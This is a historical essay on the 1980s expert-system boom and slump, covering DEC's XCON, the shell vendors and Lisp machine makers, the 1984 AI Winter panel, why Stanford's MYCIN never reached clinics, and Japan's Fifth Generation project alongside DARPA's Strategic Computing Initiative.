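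John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program for the job, which he called R1 and DEC called XCON. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes how he built it. He began in December 1978 with five or six days of lessons and two manuals. Four months later the program had fewer than 200 rules about VAX computers and could handle only the simplest orders. Specialists then spent four months pointing out mistakes in its output. For each mistake, McDermott found the rule responsible and asked the specialist what was wrong with its conditions. He then corrected the rule, or split it in two for cases that needed different treatment.

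By June 1980 the program had 772 rules. The usual figure of 480 covers only the configuration rules; the rest held general knowledge the program needed to apply them. One rule, slightly simplified, was that if the program was assigning devices to controllers, and a disk drive with two ports had no controller yet, and two controllers of the right type had no devices, it should assign the drive to both.

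A separate part of the program, the inference engine, applied the rules. It kept a list of facts about the order and the unfinished design. In each cycle it compared the rules' conditions with this list, picked a rule whose conditions all held, and carried out that rule's action. This changed the list, so different rules applied in the next cycle. An average order took 1,056 rule applications and two and a half minutes of computer time.

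This design largely avoided the combinatorial explosion. On average, three rules could follow any given rule, which allows 59,049 different continuations over ten steps. But McDermott wrote the conditions so that a rule applied only when its action led towards a working design, and the program rarely had to undo a step. The main exception was placing modules along one of the computer's internal connections, where it sometimes had to try several sequences. Lighthill's objection to such short cuts still held, because people had to supply all the knowledge, and rules about VAX cabinets were useless for anything else.

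In late 1979 six specialists tested the program on 50 orders, spending one to two hours on each. They found 12 errors in its knowledge. After corrections, the program configured all 50 correctly, but this second run used the same orders, so it did not test whether the program would make mistakes on others.

### A yearly saving or a total?

The best-known figure for XCON's savings is $40 million, but accounts disagree on the period it covers. Haigh reports that DEC claimed savings of more than $40 million a year from XCON and a related system. A University of Auckland text also gives about $40 million a year as DEC's claim. Another popular version gives $40 million as the total over six years. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* and Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* both give $25 million a year for XCON alone, and the latter adds that the program had processed 80,000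 orders by 1986.

The evidence better supports the yearly reading, because at $25 million a year, XCON would have passed $40 million in total within two years. The larger yearly figure probably covers more than one system.

The amounts are harder to confirm, because they seem to come from DEC, which had reasons to advertise AI. It sold computers for AI work, and in 1984 it paid $2 million for a tenth of Carnegie Group, an expert systems company that John McDermott had helped to found. Still, if DEC handled the 80,000 orders over about six years, $25 million a year comes to roughly $1,900 an order, or less in 1986 if orders were growing. That is believable for a program that, by most accounts, cut months from delivery times.

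### Why maintenance paid at DEC

XCON was never finished, because DEC kept adding products. Polit, who worked on AI at DEC, reports in *R1 And Beyond* that the program grew from about 750 rules on delivery to 2,500 by 1984. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Most of the engineers who took over XCON had no AI expertise, and none knew its programming language. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain it alone. DEC then set up a training programme with fourteen weeks of classes and a nine-month apprenticeship. By 1989 it had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems.

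The difficulty arose partly because the rules were independent. Anyone could add one without rewriting the program, but it would apply whenever its conditions held, including in situations its author had not considered. With thousands of rules, such side effects are hard to predict. Middlesex University records that XCON eventually needed expensive rewriting to keep working.

A rough calculation shows why DEC could bear this cost and a smaller manufacturer could not. The $40 million saving and the 59 staff are reported figures. The rest is assumed: each maintainer costs $100,000 a year including overheads, savings rise in proportion to orders, and the number of maintainers depends on the number of products and how often they change.

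| | DEC | Same products, a tenth of the orders | Simpler products, a hundredth of the orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly saving | $40 million | $4 million | $400,000 |
| Maintenance staff | 59 | 59 | 6 |
| Yearly staff cost | $5.9 million | $5.9 million | $600,000 |
| Net result | gain of $34.1 million | loss of $1.9 million | loss of $200,000 |

A company with DEC's products would need about 15 percent of DEC's orders to break even. Under much harsher assumptions, with a saving of only $25 million and a cost of $200,000 per maintainer, DEC would still gain $13.2 million. The result in the last column is more sensitive to the assumptions, since a firm that needed only three maintainers would gain $100,000. But the table leaves out the cost of building the system, and a shortage of AI specialists was pushing up their wages.

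### Unusual cases

Expert systems were also brittle. Senator uses the word for programs whose results became unreliable at or beyond the edge of their knowledge. Human specialists usually notice when a question falls outside their field, but an expert system applies a rule whenever its conditions match and has no common sense to detect an odd case.

DEC could tolerate XCON's errors. Middlesex University puts the program's accuracy at 95 to 98 percent, which would mean 1,600 to 4,000 faulty configurations in 80,000 orders. But the result of an error was a wrong or missing part, and a technician still had to assemble the machine. The same error rate would have mattered far more in a program such as MYCIN, which advised on blood infections.

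Douglas Lenat tried to fix brittleness by writing down everyday knowledge as rules, in a project called Cyc. He estimated that an encyclopedia's worth would take one person about 2,000 years. The system was then supposed to learn the rest by reading. It grew to 30 million rules, but Lenat's larger plan failed, partly because nobody could make so much knowledge consistent.

### The companies that sold empty shells

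Most of the new software companies sold shells, which customers had to fill with their own rules, rather than finished systems like XCON. The press called the four leading companies the "Gang of Four". *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), a thesis based partly on interviews with people from the industry, describes what happened to them up to the late 1990s.

| Company | Founded | Money raised by 1986 | End |
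|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 1979 | $15 million | acquired in 1999 |
| IntelliCorp | 1980 | $29 million | sold its assets in 2019 |
| Teknowledge | 1981 | $17 million | stopped operating between 2007 and 2010 |
| Carnegie Group | 1983 | $11 million | acquired in 1998 for $35 million |

The companies expected customers' computer departments to install the shells after a little training. But IntelliCorp found that its own engineers had built, or closely helped to build, most of the successful systems based on its shell. This consulting helped customers make progress but was less profitable than selling software, because revenue grew only as fast as the staff. The shells also used the AI language Lisp, while customers kept their data in systems written in other languages. Customers often had to write the connecting software themselves, and few had anyone who knew Lisp.

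Some projects failed for reasons unrelated to the technology. One program, based on IntelliCorp's shell, helped Northwest Orient airline get the best price for each seat. The airline merged with a competitor while the work was under way and dropped the project as a distraction.

Sales fell far short of forecasts. Expert systems brought in $74 million in 1985. The next year, predictions for the whole AI market in 1990 ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion, but Phillips puts the actual 1990 figure at around $400 million. Senator's estimate of about $1 billion for 1985 is for investment rather than sales, and companies such as IBM and General Motors were also developing systems for their own use. A large company could therefore cut AI spending sharply by closing its AI group, with little effect on the shell makers' sales.

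Government money had hidden some of these weaknesses. DARPA sponsored research and was also, directly or through contractors, an important source of customers. When it cut back in the late 1980s, companies that were used to government work struggled to replace that work. Inference coped better. It had few ties to the leading university laboratories and found DARPA contracts hard to win, so it had already had to look for private customers. In 1992 Carnegie Group lost its defence business, which had provided 40 percent of its revenue, and dismissed a fifth of its staff.

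### The Lisp machine market

In Lisp, each piece of data carries a tag that shows its type. This makes it easy to change programs and try out ideas quickly, but Lisp programs ran slowly on ordinary computers. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., which both came out of MIT, sold workstations with processors designed for Lisp. Texas Instruments and Xerox also entered the market. In the early 1980s the machines cost roughly $50,000 to $150,000 each.

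Lisp machines could keep their speed advantage only if their specialised processors improved as fast as ordinary ones. Suppose a Lisp machine ran Lisp eight times as fast as a general workstation. If ordinary chips doubled in speed every 18 months and the Lisp processor stayed the same, the lead would disappear in four and a half years. Makers of general workstations, such as Sun and Apollo, had many more customers to pay for new designs. By about 1987 their machines were good enough, and a company called Lucid sold versions of Lisp for them.

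The market for Lisp machines then collapsed. A common estimate of its size is half a billion dollars, but Phillips warns that even reputable magazines printed very different figures for the AI industry in the same year. By the early 1990s Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. had failed. Lucid, whose product had helped customers do without Lisp machines, had failed too. Texas Instruments and Xerox left the field.

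This was a failure of a type of computer, and it is weak evidence about the programs. Customers who gave up a Lisp machine could run the same kind of software on a cheaper computer, which should have helped the software companies. IntelliCorp adapted its shell for powerful personal computers in 1988 and made a profit of almost $1 million on revenue of $22 million in 1989, two years after the hardware crash. According to Phillips, that was its last profitable year. The usual date of 1987 for the start of the winter is therefore right for Lisp machines but too early for at least some of the software business.

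### The 1984 panel

Researchers discussed a possible crash while the boom was still growing. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel at the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Drew McDermott of Yale University opened the discussion, and John McDermott, the designer of XCON, spoke last. The other speakers were the journalist Mitchell Waldrop of Science magazine, Roger Schank of Yale, Ron Ohlander of DARPA and B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University. The published list of authors leaves out Ohlander. Marvin Minsky, who often gets credit for the warning, was not on the panel.

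Drew McDermott described a worst case in which DARPA's Strategic Computing programme collapsed within five years, every start-up failed, large companies lost interest, and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. He said some people called this the "AI Winter". He did not think it likely, even in a milder form, but he wanted researchers to prevent it by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public".

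Schank was more worried. Large companies were setting up AI groups with people who had read a book on the subject. He expected these groups to disappoint and the companies' presidents to complain to the Secretary of Defense, far above the DARPA officials who understood the research. He considered the press irrelevant. He also admitted that a colleague had been right to tell him ten years earlier that he was promising too much.

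John McDermott argued against the warning, though some later accounts list him among those who gave it. He discussed four mistaken beliefs customers might hold about what AI systems could do, how much training it took to build them, how often projects succeeded and how accurate the results were. In each case, he thought disappointed customers would become better informed rather than withdraw their money. When someone in the audience asked for successful systems other than XCON, he named several, but he did not know how much companies outside DEC used theirs or what they saved.

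Ohlander expected a shakeout among both hardware and expert systems companies, and government funding to hold steady or rise. He was right about the companies, and about federal money until 1988. Haigh writes that the worst case came true by the end of the decade "just as described". This is slightly overstated, since the four leading makers of expert system shells all survived in some form into the late 1990s.

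Waldrop was the only panellist who discussed possible harm at any length. He had spent part of that week at a seminar with members of the public, and reported fears about lost jobs, invasion of privacy and control by powerful institutions. He thought these fears were reasonable, and mentioned that a language program might one day monitor telephone calls. He wanted the field to think about such problems and take a position on them, but did not suggest holding any system back.

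### Why the warnings changed little

The panelists disagreed. Two members, one from the main funding agency, told the audience that support would probably continue. Even Drew McDermott thought a crash unlikely, so the audience had no strong reason to act differently.

The people making the largest promises also profited from them. Phillips writes that company executives did not intend to slow publicity that brought in customers and investors. In 1986 IntelliCorp's shares traded at about 50 times its projected earnings. Several leading researchers had founded companies, including Schank, John McDermott and Stanford's Edward Feigenbaum, who co-founded three. Founders who described the technology modestly risked losing money to competitors who promised more.

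Some customers did show restraint. A man from a very large company told the panel that his AI group of four chose modest projects and was trying to stop using the term "AI". Polit had warned other companies against inflated expectations. Such caution may have protected their own projects, but it did not change what vendors promised everyone else.

More modest claims throughout the industry would probably have made the boom smaller and the decline less severe. But rules would have been no cheaper to maintain, and ordinary computers would still have overtaken Lisp machines.

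### Databases, disowned successes and the nature of expertise

Menzies (2003), in *21st-Century AI*, blames unrealistic expectations and compares the boom with the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s. Haigh's comparison with relational databases suggests that this is only part of the answer. Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, also began as a bold idea, and people disputed whether it was practical. IBM and the University of California, Berkeley built impressive prototypes, and start-ups with close ties to universities then sold the software, as happened with expert systems. But the database companies thrived, and Oracle became one of the world's most successful businesses.

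Haigh argues that the difference arose because most companies could not build the skills they needed to use expert systems. They had bought software to automate expertise and then had to hire new experts to maintain it. The contents of the two products probably mattered too. A company fills a database with orders and payments in the course of ordinary business, but someone has to interview specialists for every set of rules in an expert system. The comparison shows that ambitious claims need not end in a slump if customers can profit from the product, though one pair of technologies can't prove a general law.

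*NLP Meets the World* summarises three conditions in James Hendler's account. The first was the fall in US government funding in the 1970s. Hendler thought its effect took five to ten years to appear, because projects already approved continued until they finished. The second was that AI researchers "disowned" expert systems, despite their success in industry, and turned to subjects where they had made less progress. The third was that AI hardware rapidly became cheaper and easier to own, which upset the balance of power within research.

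The first condition doesn't fit the dates well. If the effects of the mid-1970s cuts were delayed by five to ten years, they should have hurt the field between about 1979 and 1985, when it was receiving a lot of money. There is good evidence for the second condition. Schank told the 1984 panel that he didn't much believe in expert systems, and repeated a joke that they contained no AI. Phillips took her title from a similar remark, that people stopped calling a program AI once it worked. The third condition explains the fall of the Lisp machine makers well, but cheap hardware alone should have made AI easier to sell.

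The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, thought expert systems had a deeper flaw. In *Mind over Machine* (1986) they argued that beginners follow rules, while experts recognise a situation from long experience and see what to do. In their view, experts who have to state their knowledge as rules fall back on what they learned as beginners, so a program built from those rules may become competent but never expert. But Feigenbaum thought a program with a few hundred carefully chosen rules could match a highly skilled professional.

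Much of XCON's task already consisted of applying written rules, so it does not settle the argument. PROSPECTOR counts somewhat against the brothers, since it performed nearly as well as geological consultants. But the cost of maintenance explains the slump better than their criticism does. Many companies would have been happy with a merely competent program if they could have afforded to keep it up to date.

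### How long the slump lasted, and where

Haigh's case for a two-decade slump rests mainly on how often books in English used certain terms. In the late 1980s, "expert systems" appeared as often as "artificial intelligence". Use of both terms then fell sharply, and by 2010 mentions of AI were below a third of their peak and still declining. Attendance at AI conferences did not fully recover until the early 2010s. Nobody won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work in AI between 1995 and 2010.

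All of this measures prestige more directly than money. Part of the decline was also a change in name, since companies in the 1990s sold rule-based automation as "business logic". Senator adds that Oracle and other database makers built rule processing into their own products. Companies could therefore keep using expert-system methods without buying anything called AI.

Universities changed more slowly than companies. Haigh found no sign that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left the field in large numbers. In 1991, well after the Lisp machine crash, the main American computing societies listed AI and robotics among the ten subjects every computer science student should cover. Research grants did become harder to get, which left fewer openings for graduate students and young researchers. Haigh gives no totals for those grants, so twenty years of reduced interest is better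 supported than twenty years of reduced funding.

The slump was also not worldwide, since AI kept growing in South Korea. Haigh's evidence of decline covers only the United States and Britain, and South Korea's growth alone doesn't establish how AI fared elsewhere.

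## Medical diagnosis programs that stayed out of clinics

MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on infections, was the best-known expert system in medicine, but it never entered routine use, unlike XCON, which DEC relied on every day. MYCIN did as well as specialists in a blinded test, but its makers had already shelved it by the time the results appeared in 1979. Their own accounts mostly give reasons such as slow consultations and a lack of money and staff. A popular retelling, *The Doctor Program That Outperformed Doctors*, instead attributes the lack of use to worries about liability and trust, which would mean that caution about deployment kept a good program out of use in the years before the slump.

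### What MYCIN did

A doctor treating a severe infection often has to choose drugs a day or two before the laboratory can identify the cause. The program MYCIN started from the question of which of the 120 organisms on its list might need treatment, and worked backwards through about 450 rules to the facts it needed. It usually asked the doctor 50 or 60 questions, then recommended drugs to cover the most likely and most dangerous causes. A doctor who typed "WHY" in reply to a question saw the rule that prompted it.

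### The blinded test

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested the program on ten patients with meningitis. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose difficult cases from a county hospital's records, with at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a junior hospital doctor and a medical student all prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers also included the treatment each patient had actually received.

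Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a computer. They rated a prescription acceptable if it matched their own choice or was a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable cause |
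|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 55.5% on average (42.5% to 62.5%) | 3 to 5 of 10 | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Junior hospital doctor | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

The 65 percent is an approval rate from judges who often disagreed with one another, so it does not mean that MYCIN was wrong a third of the time. Some retellings, including Defense Media Network's *DARPA and the Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*, give 69 percent and call it accuracy. MYCIN led the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80.

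Ten cases are too few to rule out serious failures. A program that missed a treatable cause in a quarter of such cases would have about a 6 percent chance of missing none in ten. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that the sample was small, but they had also tried the program on several hundred other cases, with good results. They had not tested whether doctors would use it or whether patients would benefit.

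### Why its makers shelved it

In *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter of a 1984 book about the project, the Stanford researchers wrote that they could have tested MYCIN in a clinic with little extra work. They chose not to because they expected doctors to reject it for "mundane reasons quite separate from its excellent decision-making performance".

Time was probably the most important of these. A doctor had to find a free terminal, log on and type the answers, many of them laboratory results other Stanford computers already held. When the shared research computer was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes or even an hour, which the researchers considered "clearly unacceptable". Phoning a specialist was much easier. Most doctors were also satisfied with their own choice of antibiotics, although studies showed that they often chose badly.

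The researchers considered a link to the laboratory's computers, which would have removed some of the typing. They lacked the resources for it, and they also doubted that a research machine could give doctors a reliable service.

MYCIN's rules also needed more work. They covered only a few kinds of infection, and the two physicians who might have extended them were leaving Stanford. The researchers stopped updating the program in late 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made its advice out of date. The researchers also admitted they had lost enthusiasm for getting MYCIN into clinics and preferred to work on its scientific weaknesses in new programs.

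Money for the medical side had run out before then. According to the book's closing chapter, *Major Lessons from This Work*, government agencies with clinical interests wanted a finished program for hospitals and thought adding more infections would be enough. Other agencies accepted that the work still needed research, but would not pay for both medicine and AI. The National Institutes of Health supported MYCIN for three years. After that, only the AI research found sponsors, including DARPA and the National Science Foundation. The loss of funding therefore helped keep MYCIN out of clinics, rather than the other way round.

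### How much liability and ethics mattered

The closing chapter argues that programs must explain their advice, and liability is one "element" of that argument, along with professional pride. A doctor who prescribed a drug without understanding why might be legally negligent. The researchers responded by building explanations into MYCIN. To explain why nobody used MYCIN routinely, the chapter instead cites the cost of suitable computers, gaps in the program's knowledge and its poor interface.

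Shortliffe and Clancey's *Anticipating the Second Decade* (1984) listed legal liability among the major practical barriers to medical AI as a whole, along with linking programs to patient records and training users. Edward Shortliffe had created MYCIN, so his view counts for a lot, but it is weak evidence that liability decided MYCIN's fate six years earlier.

Doctors seem to have been only mildly worried. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians how likely various effects of computer consultants were, on a scale from −2 (likely) to +2 (unlikely). "Serious legal and ethical problems" scored +0.32, or slightly unlikely. The physicians thought it slightly likely that the programs would increase government control of medicine (−0.26) and that patients would blame the programs for mistakes (−0.23). They most wanted the programs to explain their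 advice, and did not insist on perfect diagnoses.

This survey has two weaknesses. More than half of the physicians had signed up for a course on medical computing, and they were more optimistic than the rest. The survey also took place in 1980, after the researchers had shelved MYCIN, so it can't establish why they shelved it. It does make a widespread fear of lawsuits less plausible.

Some ethical objections were much stronger. In 1980 the physician and essayist Lewis Thomas wrote in the New England Journal of Medicine that he found the ambition to build machines smarter than people "wrong in a deep sense, maybe even evil". He was thinking of a worldwide network of computers that did all of humanity's thinking. Shortliffe and his colleague Bruce Buchanan replied that medical programs were there to assist doctors. MYCIN's makers had modelled it on a specialist advising a colleague and never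 planned for it to treat patients unsupervised.

Reviewers outside Stanford stressed technical limits. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, reported that few, if any, programs were advising physicians. They blamed rules that interacted unpredictably and contained no knowledge of how diseases develop. The exceptions handled narrow tasks, such as interpreting lung-function tests. They observed that people tolerate a missed fault in a telephone network more readily than a wrong diagnosis in a seriously ill patient. Caution and technical limits are hard to separate here, because the programs were not reliable enough for work in which errors could harm patients.

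Interweave Consulting's *real doctoring more about perception* (2017) quotes an objection to the idea that data entry kept MYCIN out of clinics: hospitals have had electronic records for years and still do not use it. The objection is fair if typing was supposed to be the only obstacle. But by 2017 MYCIN's rules were almost forty years out of date, so the fact that hospitals still did not use it is poor evidence about the decision in 1978.

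### ONCOCIN, a program that doctors used

Shortliffe's group next built ONCOCIN, which advised on chemotherapy. It entered limited use in Stanford's cancer clinic in May 1981. The patients it covered were on experimental treatment plans, and the written plans supplied much of the knowledge that the researchers would otherwise have had to get from specialists.

ONCOCIN replaced a paper form that doctors already had to fill in, and copied its layout. Doctors needed only half an hour of training, and a session took five to seven minutes. A fast program collected the doctor's entries while a second program worked out the treatment in the background, which avoided MYCIN's long pauses.

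The program ran under several safeguards. Doctors examined the patient before using it and could change any recommendation. They could leave most of the form blank, but had to enter the blood counts and recent radiation treatment that mattered most for a safe dose. They also checked and signed the printed notes. The researchers held back the most complicated treatment plan, for a type of lung cancer, until they had tested it thoroughly. This caution delayed one part of the program while doctors used the rest.

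ONCOCIN is good evidence that liability alone did not keep MYCIN out of use. Doctors at the same university used ONCOCIN under much the same law, less than three years after the researchers shelved MYCIN. The comparison is not exact, because a doctor who followed ONCOCIN was usually following a written plan that the clinic had already adopted, which gave more protection than MYCIN's advice would have.

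### The legal debate and the FDA

The legal debate grew in the 1980s, after the decision on MYCIN. Miller, Schaffner and Meisel (1985), in *Ethical and Legal Issues Related to the Use of Computer Programs*, asked who should use medical programs, in what situations, and what legal status the programs' advice had. Liability could also give doctors a reason to use the programs. Hafner, Filipowicz and Whitely (1989), in *Computers in medicine*, warned that doctors might be liable for failing to use an available technology that reduced the risk to patients.

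Since 1976, US law had required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate products intended to diagnose or treat disease. GAO's *Software Used in Medical Devices Needs Better Controls* (1981), a letter from Congress's audit office to the head of the FDA, raised the question of software. The FDA did not issue a draft policy on software until September 1987.

Under the draft, the FDA would not review a program before sale if a qualified person could step in when something went wrong, which the draft called "competent human intervention". The draft also exempted programs for teaching and non-clinical research, and those that practitioners made for their own practice, as *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics* (Watson, Chapman and colleagues, 2023) explains. A second draft in 1989 kept these rules, and the FDA followed them for almost twenty years.

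The FDA was still working out what competent intervention meant. In May 1988, Newsline, the news section of the Journal of Nuclear Medicine, reported that one open question was whether an expert system that gives a doctor a list of probable diagnoses also gives enough information for the doctor to notice a mistake. Harold Schoolman of the National Library of Medicine thought the case for regulation was much stronger if doctors accepted the output on faith.

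MYCIN would probably have qualified for exemption under the FDA's draft, since a doctor could ask for its reasons and reject its advice. But the draft came nine years after the researchers gave up on clinical use, so it can't explain their decision. The FDA already had legal authority in 1978, but the researchers did not give regulation as a reason.

### Could a success in hospitals have sustained funding?

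The main obstacles to using MYCIN in hospitals were practical. One was the length of a consultation, which removing every legal and ethical worry would not have changed. Some people argue that caution denied AI a visible success in medicine, which might have kept money coming during the slump. The best evidence for this is that clinical agencies wanted a program they could send to hospitals, and they might have gone on paying for MYCIN if it had reached the wards.

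MYCIN also attracted money without treating patients. Defense Media Network names it, along with XCON, as one of the early successes that led to the boom in AI companies. Medical AI at Stanford kept its public funding too. SUMEX, the computing centre MYCIN had run on, was still reporting to the National Institutes of Health as a funded project in June 1986, according to its *Annual Report-Year 13* (1986).

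Success in hospitals also might not have prevented the collapse, which had other causes. Hospitals would have had the same trouble as companies in keeping their rules up to date, since new drugs kept appearing. XCON saved DEC millions of dollars a year, and the market collapsed anyway. Saving lives might have impressed funders more than saving money, but this is conjecture.

### Would early use have caused harm?

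The opposite claim is that early use would have injured patients and turned people against AI. There is some evidence that patients would have been injured. When John McCarthy tested MYCIN with deliberately absurd data, it accepted that a sample of amniotic fluid came from a male patient. Its developers knew of no way to protect it against malicious or ignorant users. In the three test cases where MYCIN did not win majority approval from the judges, it had prescribed penicillin alone, while at least half of the judges wanted two drugs until the laboratory had identified the organism. An outdated version on a hospital ward would have been more dangerous.

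But doctors also made mistakes without MYCIN. In the 1979 test, the human prescribers missed a treatable cause seven times, including two misses by the five specialists, and MYCIN never did. Using it in clinics might have prevented more harm than it caused, especially where no specialist was available.

Only a trial with patients could have settled this, and the researchers never ran the one they had planned. Shortliffe and Clancey listed seven things that developers of a medical program should show: that doctors need it, that it performs as well as experts, that it is usable, that doctors accept it, that it changes how they treat patients, that patients benefit, and that it is worth the cost. They knew of no program that had been rigorously shown to meet all seven, and most developers had tested only whether their program performed as well as experts.

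The second part of the claim, about the public reaction, is even more speculative. The nearest comparison is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that was not an AI system. Newsline reported that a software fault had allegedly caused overdoses that killed three patients and injured three others in 1985 and 1986. By 1988, medical device manufacturers were complaining that the FDA was asking more searching questions, and they worried about delays and costs. But the FDA's draft policy, which came out after the accidents, still exempted programs whose advice a doctor could competently overrule.

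## Japan's Fifth Generation and the US Strategic Computing Initiative

In October 1981 the Japanese government announced a ten-year project to develop a new kind of computer for AI. Two years later the US Congress gave DARPA new money for its own ten-year programme, Strategic Computing, which cost about $1 billion. Fear of Japan helped DARPA win that money. From late 1987 the agency cut its spending on AI, at about the time the commercial market for expert systems was failing.

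### The project in Tokyo

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which had guided much of Japan's postwar growth, began planning the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in the late 1970s. Garvey puts the budget at $500 million over three phases. The planners wanted new hardware and AI software for Japanese society in the 1990s, including computers that were easier to use in Japanese. The project was Japan's first national computing project to centre on basic research, and the planners did not intend to produce anything for sale.

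Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, whose expert systems had loosely inspired the Fifth Generation project, advised its planners. In an invited speech at the conference that launched it, he praised its prospects and called for more international collaboration. After returning home, he toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about the project.

In 1983 he and the writer Pamela McCorduck set out the warning in *The Fifth Generation*. They argued that knowledge was becoming more important to national wealth than raw materials, and that Japan, which had few raw materials, therefore had to dominate computing and build a "knowledge industry". They saw Japan's AI project as a bid to become the world's leading industrial power, which would leave the United States as "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". They called for a large American project in response,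 which they considered essential to national defence.

The argument shows that Japan had a motive to succeed, but gives no reason to expect that it would. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, who wrote the early conversation program ELIZA, criticised this weakness in a 1983 review. He pointed out that leaders of American AI had described nearly the same abilities as close to being achieved "a quarter of a century ago", referring to forecasts Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made in 1958.

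### Threats in place of promises

Garvey argues that threats helped attract AI funding in the 1980s, as promises had in the 1950s and 1960s. Both are predictions about the technology. After the disappointments of the 1970s, American sponsors no longer trusted researchers who promised intelligent machines, but they might still pay to stop Japan from building them first.

Feigenbaum told a House committee that reasoning machines were "the manifest destiny of computing". In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide to the House Armed Services Committee, complained that DARPA seemed indifferent to Japan and urged it to spend substantially more than the $50 million it wanted for the first year of Strategic Computing.

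DARPA's leaders did not believe that Japan was a threat. Robert Cooper, the director, and Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, had both visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path. Cooper still used the threat as an argument in private talks with members of Congress. He later told Roland that he had done so "unabashedly" and had gone to Japan to collect material for it.

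The book probably mattered less than Garvey suggests. He describes two American responses within months of it, Strategic Computing and MCC, a research consortium of computer companies. But the companies formed MCC in January 1983, and Kahn had drafted a plan for Strategic Computing by September 1982. The Japanese announcement more likely prompted both. It also helped prompt Britain's Alvey programme, and the size of the American effort inspired a European one worth $1.5 billion over five years.

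DARPA used the threat from Japan to argue for the Strategic Computing Initiative in Congress, but it still made promises to other groups. It promised the armed services specific machines by specific dates, and it offered computer researchers new money that would not come out of existing grants.

### A plan built around military uses

Kahn thought that computer chips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress, and that together they could produce intelligent machines. He wanted to fund the research and see what uses emerged. He said that asking for exact results in advance was like asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they would find.

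Cooper did not think he could persuade Congress to support that. In September 1983, while Kahn was in hospital, he had another official, Lynn Conway, oversee a new version. The final plan centred on three applications, one each for the Army, Air Force and Navy. Each application would determine what the AI software had to do, the software would determine what computers were needed, and the computers would determine the chips.

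Under this arrangement, managers had to start designing the applications before the AI existed. DARPA hired a company to build its autonomous vehicle in August 1984. The researchers who were supposed to give the vehicle better vision didn't get their contracts until 1985 and 1986, so the company had to begin with equipment it could buy.

Two members of a Defense Department advisory panel urged restraint. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work for IBM's best-known mainframe, doubted that AI was ready and feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists". Robert Everett, head of the research company MITRE, thought the military needed a better understanding of its problems more than it needed faster computers. But the panel reported in December 1984, a year after Congress had approved the money, and its overall verdict was favourable.

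### The autonomous land vehicle

The planners wanted an unmanned scout that could cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. It had to plan a route, recognise landmarks, avoid obstacles and report what it saw. They estimated that its vision alone would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, while ordinary computers ran 30 to 40 million.

Clinton Kelly, who managed the applications, asked vision researchers what schedule would be reasonable. He found their answers too conservative and "added twenty percent". After they objected, he accepted a compromise they still considered too difficult.

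Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, built the vehicle. One program found the edges of the road in video camera images and calculated a line of points along the road's centre. A second compared these points with earlier ones and chose a path, and a third steered.

In May 1985 the vehicle covered 1,016 metres of paved road in 1,060 seconds, which is walking pace. It steered by computer vision for 870 metres and relied on stored data for the rest. By November it had a laser scanner and had passed a test that required it to drive at up to 10 kilometres an hour on straight road, take a sharp curve and turn around. In 1987 it passed obstacle-avoidance tests.

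These were real advances, but the vehicle was still far from crossing open country at 60 kilometres an hour. Vision was the hardest problem. A related vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University sometimes mistook tree trunks for roads, because both had firm, straight edges, and the researchers had to mark the path with masking tape.

The demonstrations also worked against the plan's purpose. Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's AI research, worried that Martin Marietta would be too busy preparing for them to try experimental software. He paid for the Carnegie Mellon vehicle partly for that reason.

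The Army, the intended customer, saw no pressing need for a robot scout and did not help pay for its early development, according to the Good Science Project, a science policy organisation. DARPA had cancelled the vehicle by the summer of 1988. It gave more money to Carnegie Mellon's next vehicle, NavLab, which researchers were still using when Roland published his history in 2002.

### The pilot's assistant

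The Pilot's Associate was supposed to act as an extra crew member in a fighter aircraft. Five expert systems would plan the mission, monitor the aircraft, assess threats, suggest tactics and communicate with the pilot. Lockheed and McDonnell Aircraft led rival teams on contracts totaling $22 million. Each company paid half of its own costs, hoping for an advantage when the Air Force chose the maker of its next fighter.

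In a simulated mission in March 1988, Lockheed's system detected a stuck fuel valve, changed the plan, advised the pilot on evading an attack and released flares. But it needed three hours of computing for 30 minutes of flight. Lockheed had expected it to be this slow, and much faster computers were on the way.

Besides the problem of speed, the expert systems sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice because each had its own goal. Lockheed's engineers reduced these conflicts by adding a model of the pilot's plans and goals, which the program used to work out what the pilot was trying to do.

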